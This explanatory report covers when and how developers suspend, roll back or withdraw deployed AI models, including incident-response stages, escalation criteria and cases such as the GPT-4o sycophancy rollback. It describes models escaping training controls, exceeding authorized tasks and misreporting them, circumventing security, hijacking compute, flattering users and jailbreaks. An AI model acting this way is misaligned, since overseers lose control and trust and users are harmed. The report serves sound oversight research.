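# When to suspend or withdraw a deployed AI system: escalation criteria and accountability for delay

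## What it means to suspend or withdraw an AI system already in use

A deployed AI model is one used by customers, the public or the staff of the company that built it. Developers test models before release, but some dangers show up only afterwards. Someone, usually the developer but sometimes a government, then has to decide whether to restrict the model, take it offline temporarily or remove it permanently.

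An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or reveals a serious hazard. A *deployment correction* is any restriction that a developer or an authority places on a model after deployment, from blocking one user to shutting the model down. *Suspension* temporarily stops access to a model. *Withdrawal* removes a model from service with no promise of return, and *rollback* replaces the current version with an earlier one.

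O'Brien, Ee and Williams argued in *Deployment corrections* (2023), a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that testing before release will not catch everything. Evaluation tools are still new. Some hazards arise only once a model interacts with other software, other models or inventive criminals, and a model capable of deception might behave well because it had recognised a test. A model can also become more dangerous after release without being retrained, because users find better ways of prompting it or connect it to new tools. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on customers' prompts after a long period of safe use. That change alone makes autonomous agents built on the model practical, and a political group soon uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government.

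### Hosted models and open weights

Whether anyone can stop a model depends first on where its weights are stored. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. When a company hosts a model, the weights stay on servers that the company owns or rents. Users send requests to those servers through a chat app, and customers' programs send them through an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program calls on another). The model computes a response on the servers, which send back only that response.

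An operator can stop people using the model by no longer answering requests. Unlike a carmaker recalling cars, it doesn't need to get anything back from customers. It can also take milder measures by refusing only some requests, such as blocking particular users or switching off a feature.

Hosting companies already withdraw AI models routinely. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of the controls that a platform can apply while a model runs, lists both retiring an old version on a published timetable and terminating a model in an emergency. OpenAI, for example, emails customers before it retires a model and gives them a transition period. An emergency shutdown uses much the same control but gives customers no transition period.

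A model is harder to suspend or withdraw when other companies hold copies, because a partner that runs the weights on its own servers can keep using them after the developer closes its API. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to keep a record of everyone with full access to a model, and to require those partners to comply with any restriction the developer decides on.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer shut the model down. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on other hardware without sending requests to the developer, and deleting the download page doesn't disable existing copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models such as BLOOM and Meta's Llama 2 from their proposals because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" there, and Tech Policy Press (2024) reached the same conclusion in a summary of their work. A leak or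 theft of the weights has the same effect, and it can also cause problems for models that are still under their developers' control. In another of the invented scenarios, outsiders use a leaked model to craft attacks on the filters of a stronger hosted model, whose developer has to take it offline because it cannot fix the vulnerabilities fast enough.

Cloud companies can still stop some uses of a model after its weights have been released openly. Most large deployments run in their data centres, and they can cut off a customer who runs a dangerous model there. This does not affect copies that users run on their own hardware.

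### Suspending, withholding and pausing

News reports use "pause" for several different acts. Suspension takes away a model that people are using. For example, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* that Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 for every customer in June 2026 after a US government order.

Withholding a release does not take away anything users already have. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that, in the company's own tests, the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Customers had not yet built anything on the model, so the decision did not break their applications.

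Pausing training stops work on a model that may be far from release. OpenAI had also paused training a few days before it shelved Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent in a training run got past the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool-using inference on its most capable models. Inference is the running of a trained model, so the halt affected use as well as training.

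Use inside the developer's company is also deployment. Employees can give a model access to code, data and internal systems long before customers use it, and an incident can happen at that stage. Suspending only public access would leave that risk in place. The June 2026 order also covered Anthropic's foreign-national employees. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* lists this step separately from the company's halt to public releases and its delay in training the next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants risk-assessment requirements to cover models in internal use.

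### The four stages of incident response

A developer that can suspend or withdraw a system still needs to know when and how to do so. O'Brien and colleagues borrowed from cybersecurity, where companies have long experience of handling break-ins, adapting a 2012 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology into a four-stage process. They suggest having it run by a security operations centre, a team that typically monitors a company's systems around the clock.

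During *preparation*, before anything has gone wrong, staff trace possible catastrophes back to particular weaknesses, such as an insider with too much access. For each threat they choose a *trigger*, an observed event or measurement that requires or permits a stated response. If the trigger is a measurement, they also set a *threshold*, the level at which the trigger fires. They write down who does what, train people to do it, and agree with customers on what will replace the model if it goes offline. The company writes its right to restrict access into customer contracts so that a sudden shutdown does not breach them.

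*Monitoring* means watching the deployed model for those triggers. The data come from repeated capability tests, automated scans of inputs and outputs, outside researchers, user complaints and the press. Analysts have to sort the alerts, because many will be false alarms or harmless activity such as an authorised penetration test. They refer serious cases to someone with more authority. *Escalation* can mean either this referral or a move to a stronger measure.

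*Execution* starts once analysts have confirmed a serious incident. The company alerts government agencies and any other developers whose models might share the flaw, assesses how bad the incident is, and applies a deployment correction. Containment limits the damage, while remediation fixes the cause. If a user is designing a dangerous pathogen with the model's help, disabling the account contains the incident unless the user has already shared the design. The company can then only try to prevent similar incidents, for instance by limiting access to customers it has already vetted. Remediation might mean retraining the model so that it no longer helps with such work. This takes longer and needs its own testing, because a repair can introduce new faults.

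*Recovery* covers any return to service. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for redeploying a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, ideally with outside auditors checking the fix. If no adequate fix exists, the suspension becomes a withdrawal. The company also notifies its customers, considers refunds, investigates the root cause and why its threat modelling missed it, and uses what it learns to improve its preparation.

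A hypothetical incident shows how all of this could work in one night. At 1 a.m., about 15 percent of a week-old model's responses are suddenly unrelated to their prompts, and after 2 a.m. this rises to about 30 percent. One copy of the model, which a user has told to develop a universal antiviral, is hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power. When users mark 3 percent of responses "not satisfactory", an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By 5 a.m., analysts have noticed that the unrelated responses all concern biology, and they conclude that a hack has occurred. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without them. Tests identify the model itself as the hacker only after the shutdown. The company then keeps earlier versions offline too, until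 it knows whether they could do the same.

In this story, only about a tenth of the stray responses reach a human who could mark them as bad, and the rest feed into automated systems. If the limit counts all responses, a 15 percent failure rate leads to bad marks on at most 1.5 percent of them. The limit cannot be reached until the failure rate has doubled, at about 3 a.m. By then, even a well-prepared company with a working automatic trigger would have run a hijacked service for two hours.

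Real companies may be some way short of that, so the four stages are best read as a recommended design. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes current response practices as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and calls for standard playbooks tested in operation.

### What a shutdown costs

The design also assumes that somebody will withdraw the model when the evidence warrants it, and withdrawing a model is disruptive. The most immediate effect is on businesses that have built products on it, whose applications may stop working. Offering them an older version helps some of them, but an application that sends long prompts will fail on a substitute that accepts only short ones.

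An outage is dangerous for some users. O'Brien and colleagues mention emergency services and the energy sector, and warn that a shutdown could lead to deaths in certain industries. They propose keeping such customers connected where the threat allows it, and otherwise moving them to an older model, ordinary software or human operators. *SoK* (2026), a paper on AI security in critical infrastructure, likewise includes manual fallback and continuity of service in incident response. But a fallback exists only if the customer has built one. A contract that requires one can protect the developer from liability, but if the customer still neglects to build it, the people who depend on that customer will suffer anyway.

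Customers who lose a service may also move to a competitor and stay there. That competitor may be less careful, and its model might have the same flaw. A cautious company can therefore bear all the losses from a withdrawal while users face much the same danger from another company's product.

Nobody has shown how large these costs are. O'Brien and colleagues list the consequences of pulling a model, and which users are most at risk, as topics for further research. Recent evidence is only indirect. In an essay reported by Scripps News, Amodei wrote of "costly delays" from Anthropic's postponed launches, yet the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he published it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a withdrawal, which, unlike a late launch, can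 break applications that depend on the model.

The early shutdowns were easy. Microsoft pulled Tay, a chatbot, after 16 hours because its output had turned toxic. Meta pulled Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after three days because it hallucinated, producing fluent falsehoods. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been around long enough to acquire many dependent applications, and they worry that companies will become less willing to act as models are built into more products. These two cases can't test that worry, because so few users depended on either model, but it is plausible. As more customers adopt a model and put it to more sensitive uses, customers and shareholders have more reason to press the company to keep it running, and regulators might join them. Dependence can also be a technical obstacle, which is why *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to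 Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a hazard analysis, rules out any dependency that would prevent rollback or emergency shutdown.

A company can weigh these downsides properly only if it has decided beforehand what would justify accepting them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, found that at least one company had committed to removing a model from the market "as a last resort" but gave too little detail on what would trigger the removal. The first question is therefore what conditions must be met before a developer or an authority acts. Writing those conditions down may cause delay, because a company under commercial pressure can point to one that the evidence does not yet satisfy and keep waiting. The second question is whether this happens in practice. The third is who is accountable when a model stays in service too long.

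## Measures short of shutdown and the order in which they are used

A developer responding to an incident can usually do something milder than taking the whole model offline. O'Brien and colleagues sort deployment corrections into five classes. Four leave the model running but limit who may use it, how often they may use it, what it can do, or what people may use it for, and the fifth is shutdown.

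### What the milder measures stop and what they miss

The simplest measure is to block a user or a group of users. This works well if the developer knows who is responsible, though a banned person can often open another account. People who use the model through another company's app are harder to block individually, because their requests come through the app and the developer may never learn who sent them. A developer that can't identify those responsible can instead use an *allowlist*, which limits access to approved users. Developers can also launch a model with an allowlist. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports a request to OpenAI to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

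Frequency limits cap, for example, the number of prompts per hour or the number of applications customers may build on the model. They reduce the scale of misuse without identifying anyone, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest using them to slow the production of misinformation. They do little when a single answer, such as a pathogen design, is enough to cause the harm.

A developer can target restrictions on capabilities more precisely. It can filter out text that looks like malware or a viral genome, or shorten the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. It can also stop customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own examples). Most users then still have a working product. But filters miss attacks that their designers did not anticipate, and people look for *jailbreaks*, ways to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Retraining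 the model to refuse has a similar weakness. O'Brien and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, makes dangerous outputs less likely but doesn't remove the model's ability to produce them.

A developer can restrict how a model is used by banning high-stakes applications, such as self-driving cars, in its terms of service. To enforce a ban like this, the developer has to know what its customers are building. It can cut the model off from tools such as web browsing without knowing this, but that also takes the tools away from people who were using them harmlessly.

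Operators can take further partial measures with AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. A second *SoK* paper, on attacks against agents, describes several for use when monitoring detects odd behaviour. The operator can have the agent simulate its actions without carrying them out, or require a person to approve them. The operator can also revoke the agent's credentials and restrict its outgoing connections, while keeping a record of the session for investigators.

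Developers can combine measures from several classes. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, outside auditors can still fine-tune a fully general model, while other users get a narrower version that they can't fine-tune. Developers can also automate some restrictions. A filter that blocks pathogen designs has to work automatically, because the damage may be done once the text reaches the user.

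Partial measures can leave a service running but make its output worse, and a customer that checks only whether the service is up would not notice. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on firms that depend on AI, recommends that these firms decide in advance how bad the output must get before they treat the model as failed and switch to a fallback.

### Four forms of shutdown

The four forms of shutdown in O'Brien and colleagues' list differ in how much they stop and how easily a developer can reverse them. *Full market removal* ends customers' access but leaves the weights intact, so the developer can restore service later. If the developer expects to do so, the removal is a suspension, despite its name. The developer's own staff might keep using the model unless the decision covers them too. The developer can also remove earlier versions if it isn't clear whether they share the fault.

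*Powering off* means cutting power to the part of the data centre that hosts the model. This would also stop internal use and any long task the model was running there, but it would not affect copies in other data centres.

*Decommissioning* means destroying the model or the systems it depends on, by deleting data or physically destroying equipment. Nobody can then use those systems to put the model back into service. But decommissioning can also destroy evidence, so it is a poor first response to a fault that nobody understands yet. If the security team in the scenario of the hijacked requests had deleted the model that night, they could not have run the tests that identified it as the hacker.

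A *moratorium* bars the developer from redeploying the model until independent reviewers approve. It doesn't take the model offline, so it has to accompany another measure, such as market removal. It is useful because the people who lose money while the model is offline can no longer decide alone when to redeploy it.

Rollback has no entry of its own in this list, although O'Brien and colleagues use it as a fallback for customers and *AI Security Priorities* includes it among the measures open to AI providers. It removes the faulty version while leaving people with a service, but it can be difficult. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure, because an older configuration may not work with the memory the newer one stored or with the current versions of its tools. Restoring the old version also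 doesn't undo what an agent has already done in other systems. Some of those effects are irreversible, and the paper recommends identifying them before an update goes live.

### Whether milder measures must fail first

A list of measures that runs from blocking accounts to shutting down the model could be read in two ways. The developer might have to start with the mildest measure and move to a stronger one only when the last has failed, or it might be free to choose the mildest measure likely to be enough, which might mean shutting the model down immediately. Either approach could be called "graduated", and they often lead to the same choice. They differ when responders expect an untried milder measure to fail, because only the first approach requires them to try it anyway.

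O'Brien and colleagues describe the measures as a "toolbox" from which developers can "mix and match" according to the type and severity of the risk. They do not require a developer to try one class of measure before another. They also hope that having mild options will make companies act sooner, since a company that could only shut its model down might hesitate to do so as a precaution.

The scenario about the raised limit on prompts departs from a strict ladder. Journalists have exposed the campaign against the small country's government, and agents built on the same model are also stealing trade secrets about computer chips. At first the company only restores the old hourly limit, for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers. A strict ladder would start with banning the guilty accounts, since that affects the fewest people, but nobody knows who is prompting the agents that steal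 the secrets. The company spends several months identifying the culprits and restricting them before it lifts the cap.

The scenario assumes the cap was enough. Under the old limit, agents had to stop several minutes into each hour, so they could presumably still work until then. A real security team would need to check whether the cap ended the political campaign or only slowed it.

The two approaches differ more clearly in the scenario of the leaked model. The developer of the stronger model, Model C, automatically removes users it catches attacking the filters, and the filters still block some dangerous outputs. Then reports show that many attacks are going undetected and that Model C has produced a process for developing airborne rabies. Someone who favors escalating in steps could argue that the milder measures had failed and that shutdown came next.

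The company considered one last measure short of shutdown, which was to keep Model C available only to approved customers and to red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. It rejected this without trying it because anyone with the leaked model might be able to hack the approved accounts and carry on from there. The ladder rule would have required the company to offer this restricted service and wait for a break-in before shutting the model down. It might then have learned that the measure had failed only after a stranger had obtained another dangerous recipe, which a shutdown could not have retrieved.

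Both stories are invented, so they illustrate what O'Brien and colleagues propose but don't show how well it works. The ladder does protect customers from overreaction, and outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company followed it. The toolbox, by contrast, relies on the judgement of people who may badly want the mild measure to be enough.

Trying measures one by one makes sense only where a failed attempt would do little harm, as with a chatbot that is rude to customers. Where a single failure could be irreversible, the developer has to choose in advance by comparing the harm it expects under a partial restriction with the harm it expects under a full one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* says that if a model's capabilities outgrow its safeguards, operators must either strengthen the safeguards or confine the model to what the existing ones can cover.

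### Containing an incident before explaining it

Staff may have to make a forecast before they know what caused the incident. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a guide for organisations that run such systems, says staff should be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the root cause.

AI faults are hard to trace. With ordinary software, engineers can reproduce a failure, find the faulty line of code and repeat the same steps to check the repair. A language model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. The fault may also come from a combination of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and the user's own input, so investigators might narrow down the causes without finding one defect that explains the failure. Meanwhile, a gap in a filter can let through thousands of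 harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first.

In the first hour, staff block inputs known to cause the problem, switch on filters or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they use automated tools to find related variants and block those too. Repairing the model, or the classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs, takes days or weeks. Microsoft warns on its security blog against relying on block lists permanently, because attackers adapt. It also says the investigation should run alongside containment from the start, so the steps are ordered by priority and can overlap.

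The 60-minute criterion is easier to meet than it might seem. It requires only that staff *could* take an action within the hour, not that they take it or that it be strong enough. The hour starts when someone declares an incident, so a company that took two days to declare one could still pass. Microsoft tries to prevent slow declarations by making it safe for staff to raise the alarm, on the grounds that an unnecessary alarm does little harm and a late one can do a great deal. That seems right for an internal referral, but an unnecessary shutdown can't be assumed to do little harm.

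O'Brien and colleagues mention an exception from cybersecurity. Defenders sometimes leave an intruder undisturbed for a while to learn who it is and how to keep it out. This may be sensible against a spy who is only looking around, but it's much harder to justify if users are being hurt in the meantime.

### The rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI had to reverse an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026).

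*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's timeline. The company began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's messages, to reduce the worst of the behaviour quickly. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

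OpenAI used the milder measure first, but didn't wait for it to fail before starting the rollback. The new prompt was a stopgap that staff could apply at once, while the rollback took a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a service of that size evidently needs something faster than a rollback to contain an incident within an hour.

OpenAI also rolled back the update before it understood the cause. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates the company's first explanation to 29 April, when it blamed focusing too much on short-term feedback. By 2 May it had a fuller account, which it still called an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.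 The company believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Waiting for this explanation would have left users with the faulty version for about four more days.

Before the launch, some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but it did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the launch process didn't include a test for it. OpenAI trusted the favourable user data over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the data look good.

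User ratings might have failed to reveal the problem after the launch too. If people enjoyed being flattered, they would probably have given too few "not satisfactory" marks to trigger an automatic limit like the one in the story of the hijacked requests.

The rollback removed one update and left GPT-4o in service, though OpenAI has since retired the model. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, counts at least 13 lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by GPT-4o. The allegations don't prove that the model, or the restored version in particular, caused the harm. But a rollback can only make users as safe as they were with the older version.

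### Returning a model to service

After a suspension, the developer has to decide when the model is safe enough to bring back. O'Brien and colleagues advise companies to set a high bar for this and to write exceptions into contracts that guarantee minimum uptime, since such a guarantee could push a company to redeploy a dangerous model. In their scenario, the developer of Model C gets a copy of the leaked model, uses it to train its own defences, and tests the result before restoring service. They don't specify what test result would be good enough.

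One successful test is not enough to show that a fix works, because a model's outputs vary. Microsoft recommends testing a fix on many different inputs, then monitoring the system for a period that ends only when criteria set in advance are met. The tests may also need replacing. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* requires operators to redo any safety assessment that relied on contaminated criteria or data, using independent ones. The GPT-4o update shows why this matters, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both to train it and to judge it.

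The tests should also cover more than the original fault. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make it briefer and less flattering. Infobae reports that in the company's own tests, the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six measures. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. This was an ordinary update, but a team that had checked only for flattery would have missed the decline.

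OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one return to service. The company had paused its staff's access to a model built for long autonomous tasks after the model got around security restrictions. It turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to keep to its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI restored limited access. Several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

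The replays are inconclusive because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model does not always misbehave in the same way twice. OpenAI also graded its own results. It judged everything the safeguards missed to be low-severity, including a case in which the model tried and failed to log into other employees' machines without good reason. An outside reviewer might have rated that case as more severe, which is a good argument for requiring independent approval.

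Anthropic needed the government's approval to bring back Claude Fable 5, and it restored access in steps. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that selected US organisations regained access first, after the government approved it on 26 June. They used Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation then reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted its restrictions. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

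Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier to stop the jailbreak that led to the order. It blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a different jailbreak. The new classifier also flags customers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

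## Which events trigger a response

Staff can choose among these measures only after they notice that something is wrong. To notice problems, they rely on the triggers the developer chose during preparation.

### From a threat model to an action

O'Brien and colleagues use an example about biological weapons to show how a developer can choose a trigger. The developer starts with a *threat model*, a description of how a particular catastrophe could come about. In the example, an AI model makes biological weapons easier to design, so more people can do it. The developer then chooses the evidence that would show this happening. One kind is "demonstrable evidence" that someone has used the model to design a novel dangerous pathogen. Another is evidence that someone has designed a harmless biological agent using much the same capabilities.

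If the company discovers a loophole or a dangerous capability, it calls an emergency meeting and decides to keep the model available only to safety-critical customers. Everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the company has closed the loophole or removed the capability.

Designing a harmless agent is a *pre-harm trigger*, a dangerous event that prompts a response without proof that anyone was harmed. It lets the developer act before anyone designs something deadly. It is also more likely to cause a false alarm, because many biologists design harmless agents for a living. A company that cut off most of its customers whenever one of them did so could barely offer a service. Much therefore depends on which capabilities count as similar, which the example doesn't specify.

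O'Brien and colleagues call both kinds of evidence thresholds, though neither involves a number. They suggest that the same threat model might also need thresholds for the AI model's ability in fields such as virology or protein folding. For those, the developer would have to choose a test score. The 3 percent limit in the story of the hijacked requests was a numerical threshold, so software could apply it without waiting for a meeting. Developers can't write triggers for threats that nobody foresaw, so they also need a procedure for restricting the model when no trigger has fired.

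### Eight criteria for international escalation

A developer or government that deals with many kinds of incident needs a way to compare them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general procedure for deciding whether an incident calls for international coordination. The procedure does not cover whether to shut a model down, but a developer weighing a shutdown would have to ask many of the same questions.

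The criteria come from a list of 27 candidates, taken from AI regulation, incident databases and other industries. A candidate was kept if it mattered to the decision, had some precedent and could be assessed early in an incident. The intentions of the people involved were dropped, for example, because responders rarely know them at that stage.

An assessor works through eight criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes. *Escalate* means mobilising an international response, *alert* means sharing information or offering help, and *discard* means no international response is necessary.

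1. **Was AI a causal factor?** The assessor also records how confident the answer is. Unclear cases stay in the process while someone looks for better evidence.
2. **Is the system in scope?** Some laws exempt military systems. The framework as written exempts nothing.
3. **Has an immediate trigger fired?** There are three. A model has given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Someone has taken the weights of a model that could significantly increase misuse, and nobody has confirmed containment. Or the developer cannot confirm that it is able to intervene in its system, correct it or shut it down. Any of these means escalating at once.
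4. **Is the incident part of a pattern?** If a recent incident had the same root cause, the assessor adds up the harm and treats the cluster as one incident.
5. **How severe is the harm?** The assessor checks it against ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy, and grades each on a scale from 1 to 5. Level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in any one category means escalating.
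6. **Does the harm cross borders?** Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions means escalating. So does harm still spreading across borders, if containing it requires action abroad or if it is irreversible. Other harm that is spreading across borders leads to an alert.
7. **Does irreversible harm have consequences abroad?** This covers incidents that are no longer spreading but have done permanent damage that affects other countries.
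8. **Was it a serious near miss?** The assessor issues an alert if the harm would have reached Level 4 or 5 and the same failure could plausibly affect other developers' systems or other countries. Anything left over is a discard.

For the seventh criterion, Gomez and colleagues define a variable *D*, the share of the change from the earlier state that cannot be undone. It runs from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). The assessor estimates *D* separately for four tasks: halting the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the model and its data, and repairing the damage to society. The estimates can differ widely. For example, if someone poisons a model's training data, the developer can block the source but may have to retrain the whole model to remove the effects.

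Nobody knows *D* when the first reports arrive, so the assessor uses the worst value consistent with them and revises it later. This follows an argument from environmental economics that keeping options open has a value of its own when a mistake would be permanent and better information is coming. The argument favours suspending a model early, because a developer can restore access later but cannot take back a pathogen design the model has already released. The argument is weaker where the outage could itself kill people.

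Other parts of the framework are harder to apply to shutdown decisions. A developer that waits until it can't confirm that it can shut a system down has waited too long, so it needs an earlier trigger. There seems to be no agreement on where to set it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Stolen weights are a good reason to warn other countries, but shutting down the deployed system doesn't stop the stolen copy. A model that harms people in only one country may still need to be taken offline, even if the sixth criterion implies otherwise.

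Likewise, discarding an event means only that other countries do not need to get involved. Gomez and colleagues note that a serious near miss confined to one system may still need follow-up from its developer or a national authority.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

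| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, including minors | Escalate |
| Large numbers of ChatGPT users showed signs of serious mental distress | Escalate |
| The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, funded an influence campaign that used AI to mass-produce fake news | Escalate |
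| A GRU-linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate |
| Security researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, in which any role for AI was unconfirmed | Discard |
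| Israel's military reportedly used AI systems to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to a user's violent conversations before a school shooting in Canada | Discard |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which investigators could trace what the AI system had done, such as the espionage campaign. The near-miss criterion was also useful. The Moltbook researchers reported the security hole and the platform closed it within hours, so the harm reached only Level 2 or 3. If criminals had found the hole first, the harm might have reached Level 4 or 5.

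In this walkthrough, Gomez and colleagues applied their own framework to incidents they had chosen. They had no independent list of right answers to compare with, so the counts of five, two and three are not a success rate. The two Russian cases also overlap, since both include the same entry in the AI Incident Database. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and they recommend exercises with a wider range of participants.

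Some outcomes are hard to reconcile with the criteria. The military case was discarded as out of scope despite a severity score of 5, although the second criterion exempts no domain. The ricin case was also discarded, although the first criterion keeps a case open while AI's role is unclear. If the people who wrote the criteria can apply them unevenly without time pressure, a security team responding to an incident at night will probably do worse.

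Gomez and colleagues excluded the school shooting because ChatGPT could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. But OpenAI's internal systems had reportedly flagged the conversations, and a developer in that position needs a trigger for responding to dangerous users even if its model did not cause the danger.

### Why escalation rules miss incidents

From the test and a comparison with existing rules, Gomez and colleagues identify four reasons why rules fail to pick up incidents that matter.

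#### Waiting for confirmed harm

A developer may know that someone has stolen its model's weights, but it can't see what the thief does with them. The people who later deal with the victims may not know about the theft. Gomez and colleagues call this *detection asymmetry*, and they add that developers, who hold most of the early evidence, have the least incentive to report it. Most of the triggers in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act apply only after confirmed harm, so they depend on evidence that the developer is unlikely to have. Gomez and colleagues' framework includes three immediate triggers meant to close this gap.

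The idea comes from public health. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must notify the WHO of any occurrence of four diseases: smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS and a new subtype of influenza that infects people. Officials don't have to assess the severity first. This works partly because a laboratory can identify each disease, whereas no comparable test exists for whether a chatbot's help with a weapon was "expert-level".

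Financial regulation also has a trigger that can apply before harm occurs. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer incidents, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major". A successful malicious intrusion into a firm's critical systems qualifies if it may lead to data losses, even if the firm doesn't yet know whether the intruder took anything.

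#### Judging incidents one at a time

Several small failures with a common cause can add up to a serious one. Under the DORA rules, minor incidents count as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Most firms must check for recurring incidents every month.

The fourth criterion adapts this to AI, with a time limit that depends on the kind of cause. Incidents that share a technical component, such as the same model or dataset, must fall within about 30 days of each other. The limit is about 60 days for incidents with a similar pattern of use, such as how people interact with companion chatbots. It is about 90 days for similar behaviour in different models, such as flattery, because reports from separate companies take longer to accumulate.

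These limits are much shorter than DORA's six months, and an attacker could exploit that. O'Brien and colleagues warn that patient attackers space out their actions so that defenders don't connect them. Someone who found a technical flaw could use it once every five weeks, and the assessor would treat each use as a separate incident.

Getting the data is a bigger obstacle. One company can check for a shared technical cause, but usually only a central body with reports from many companies could notice the same behaviour across their models. Even those reports might not be enough. Intelligence work, journalism and media audits uncovered the GRU's campaign, which left no signal in any developer's systems.

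#### Thresholds that nobody can test

One kind of serious incident in the AI Act is an infringement of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A response team can't determine in an hour whether one has occurred. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on measurable proxies for such legal terms before an incident happens, and testing them on real cases.

The DORA rules show what testable thresholds look like. Apart from intrusions, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of the thresholds set for various kinds of impact. They include:

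- more than 10 percent of the service's clients affected, or more than 100,000 of them
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for a critical service
- an impact in two or more EU member states
- costs above €100,000

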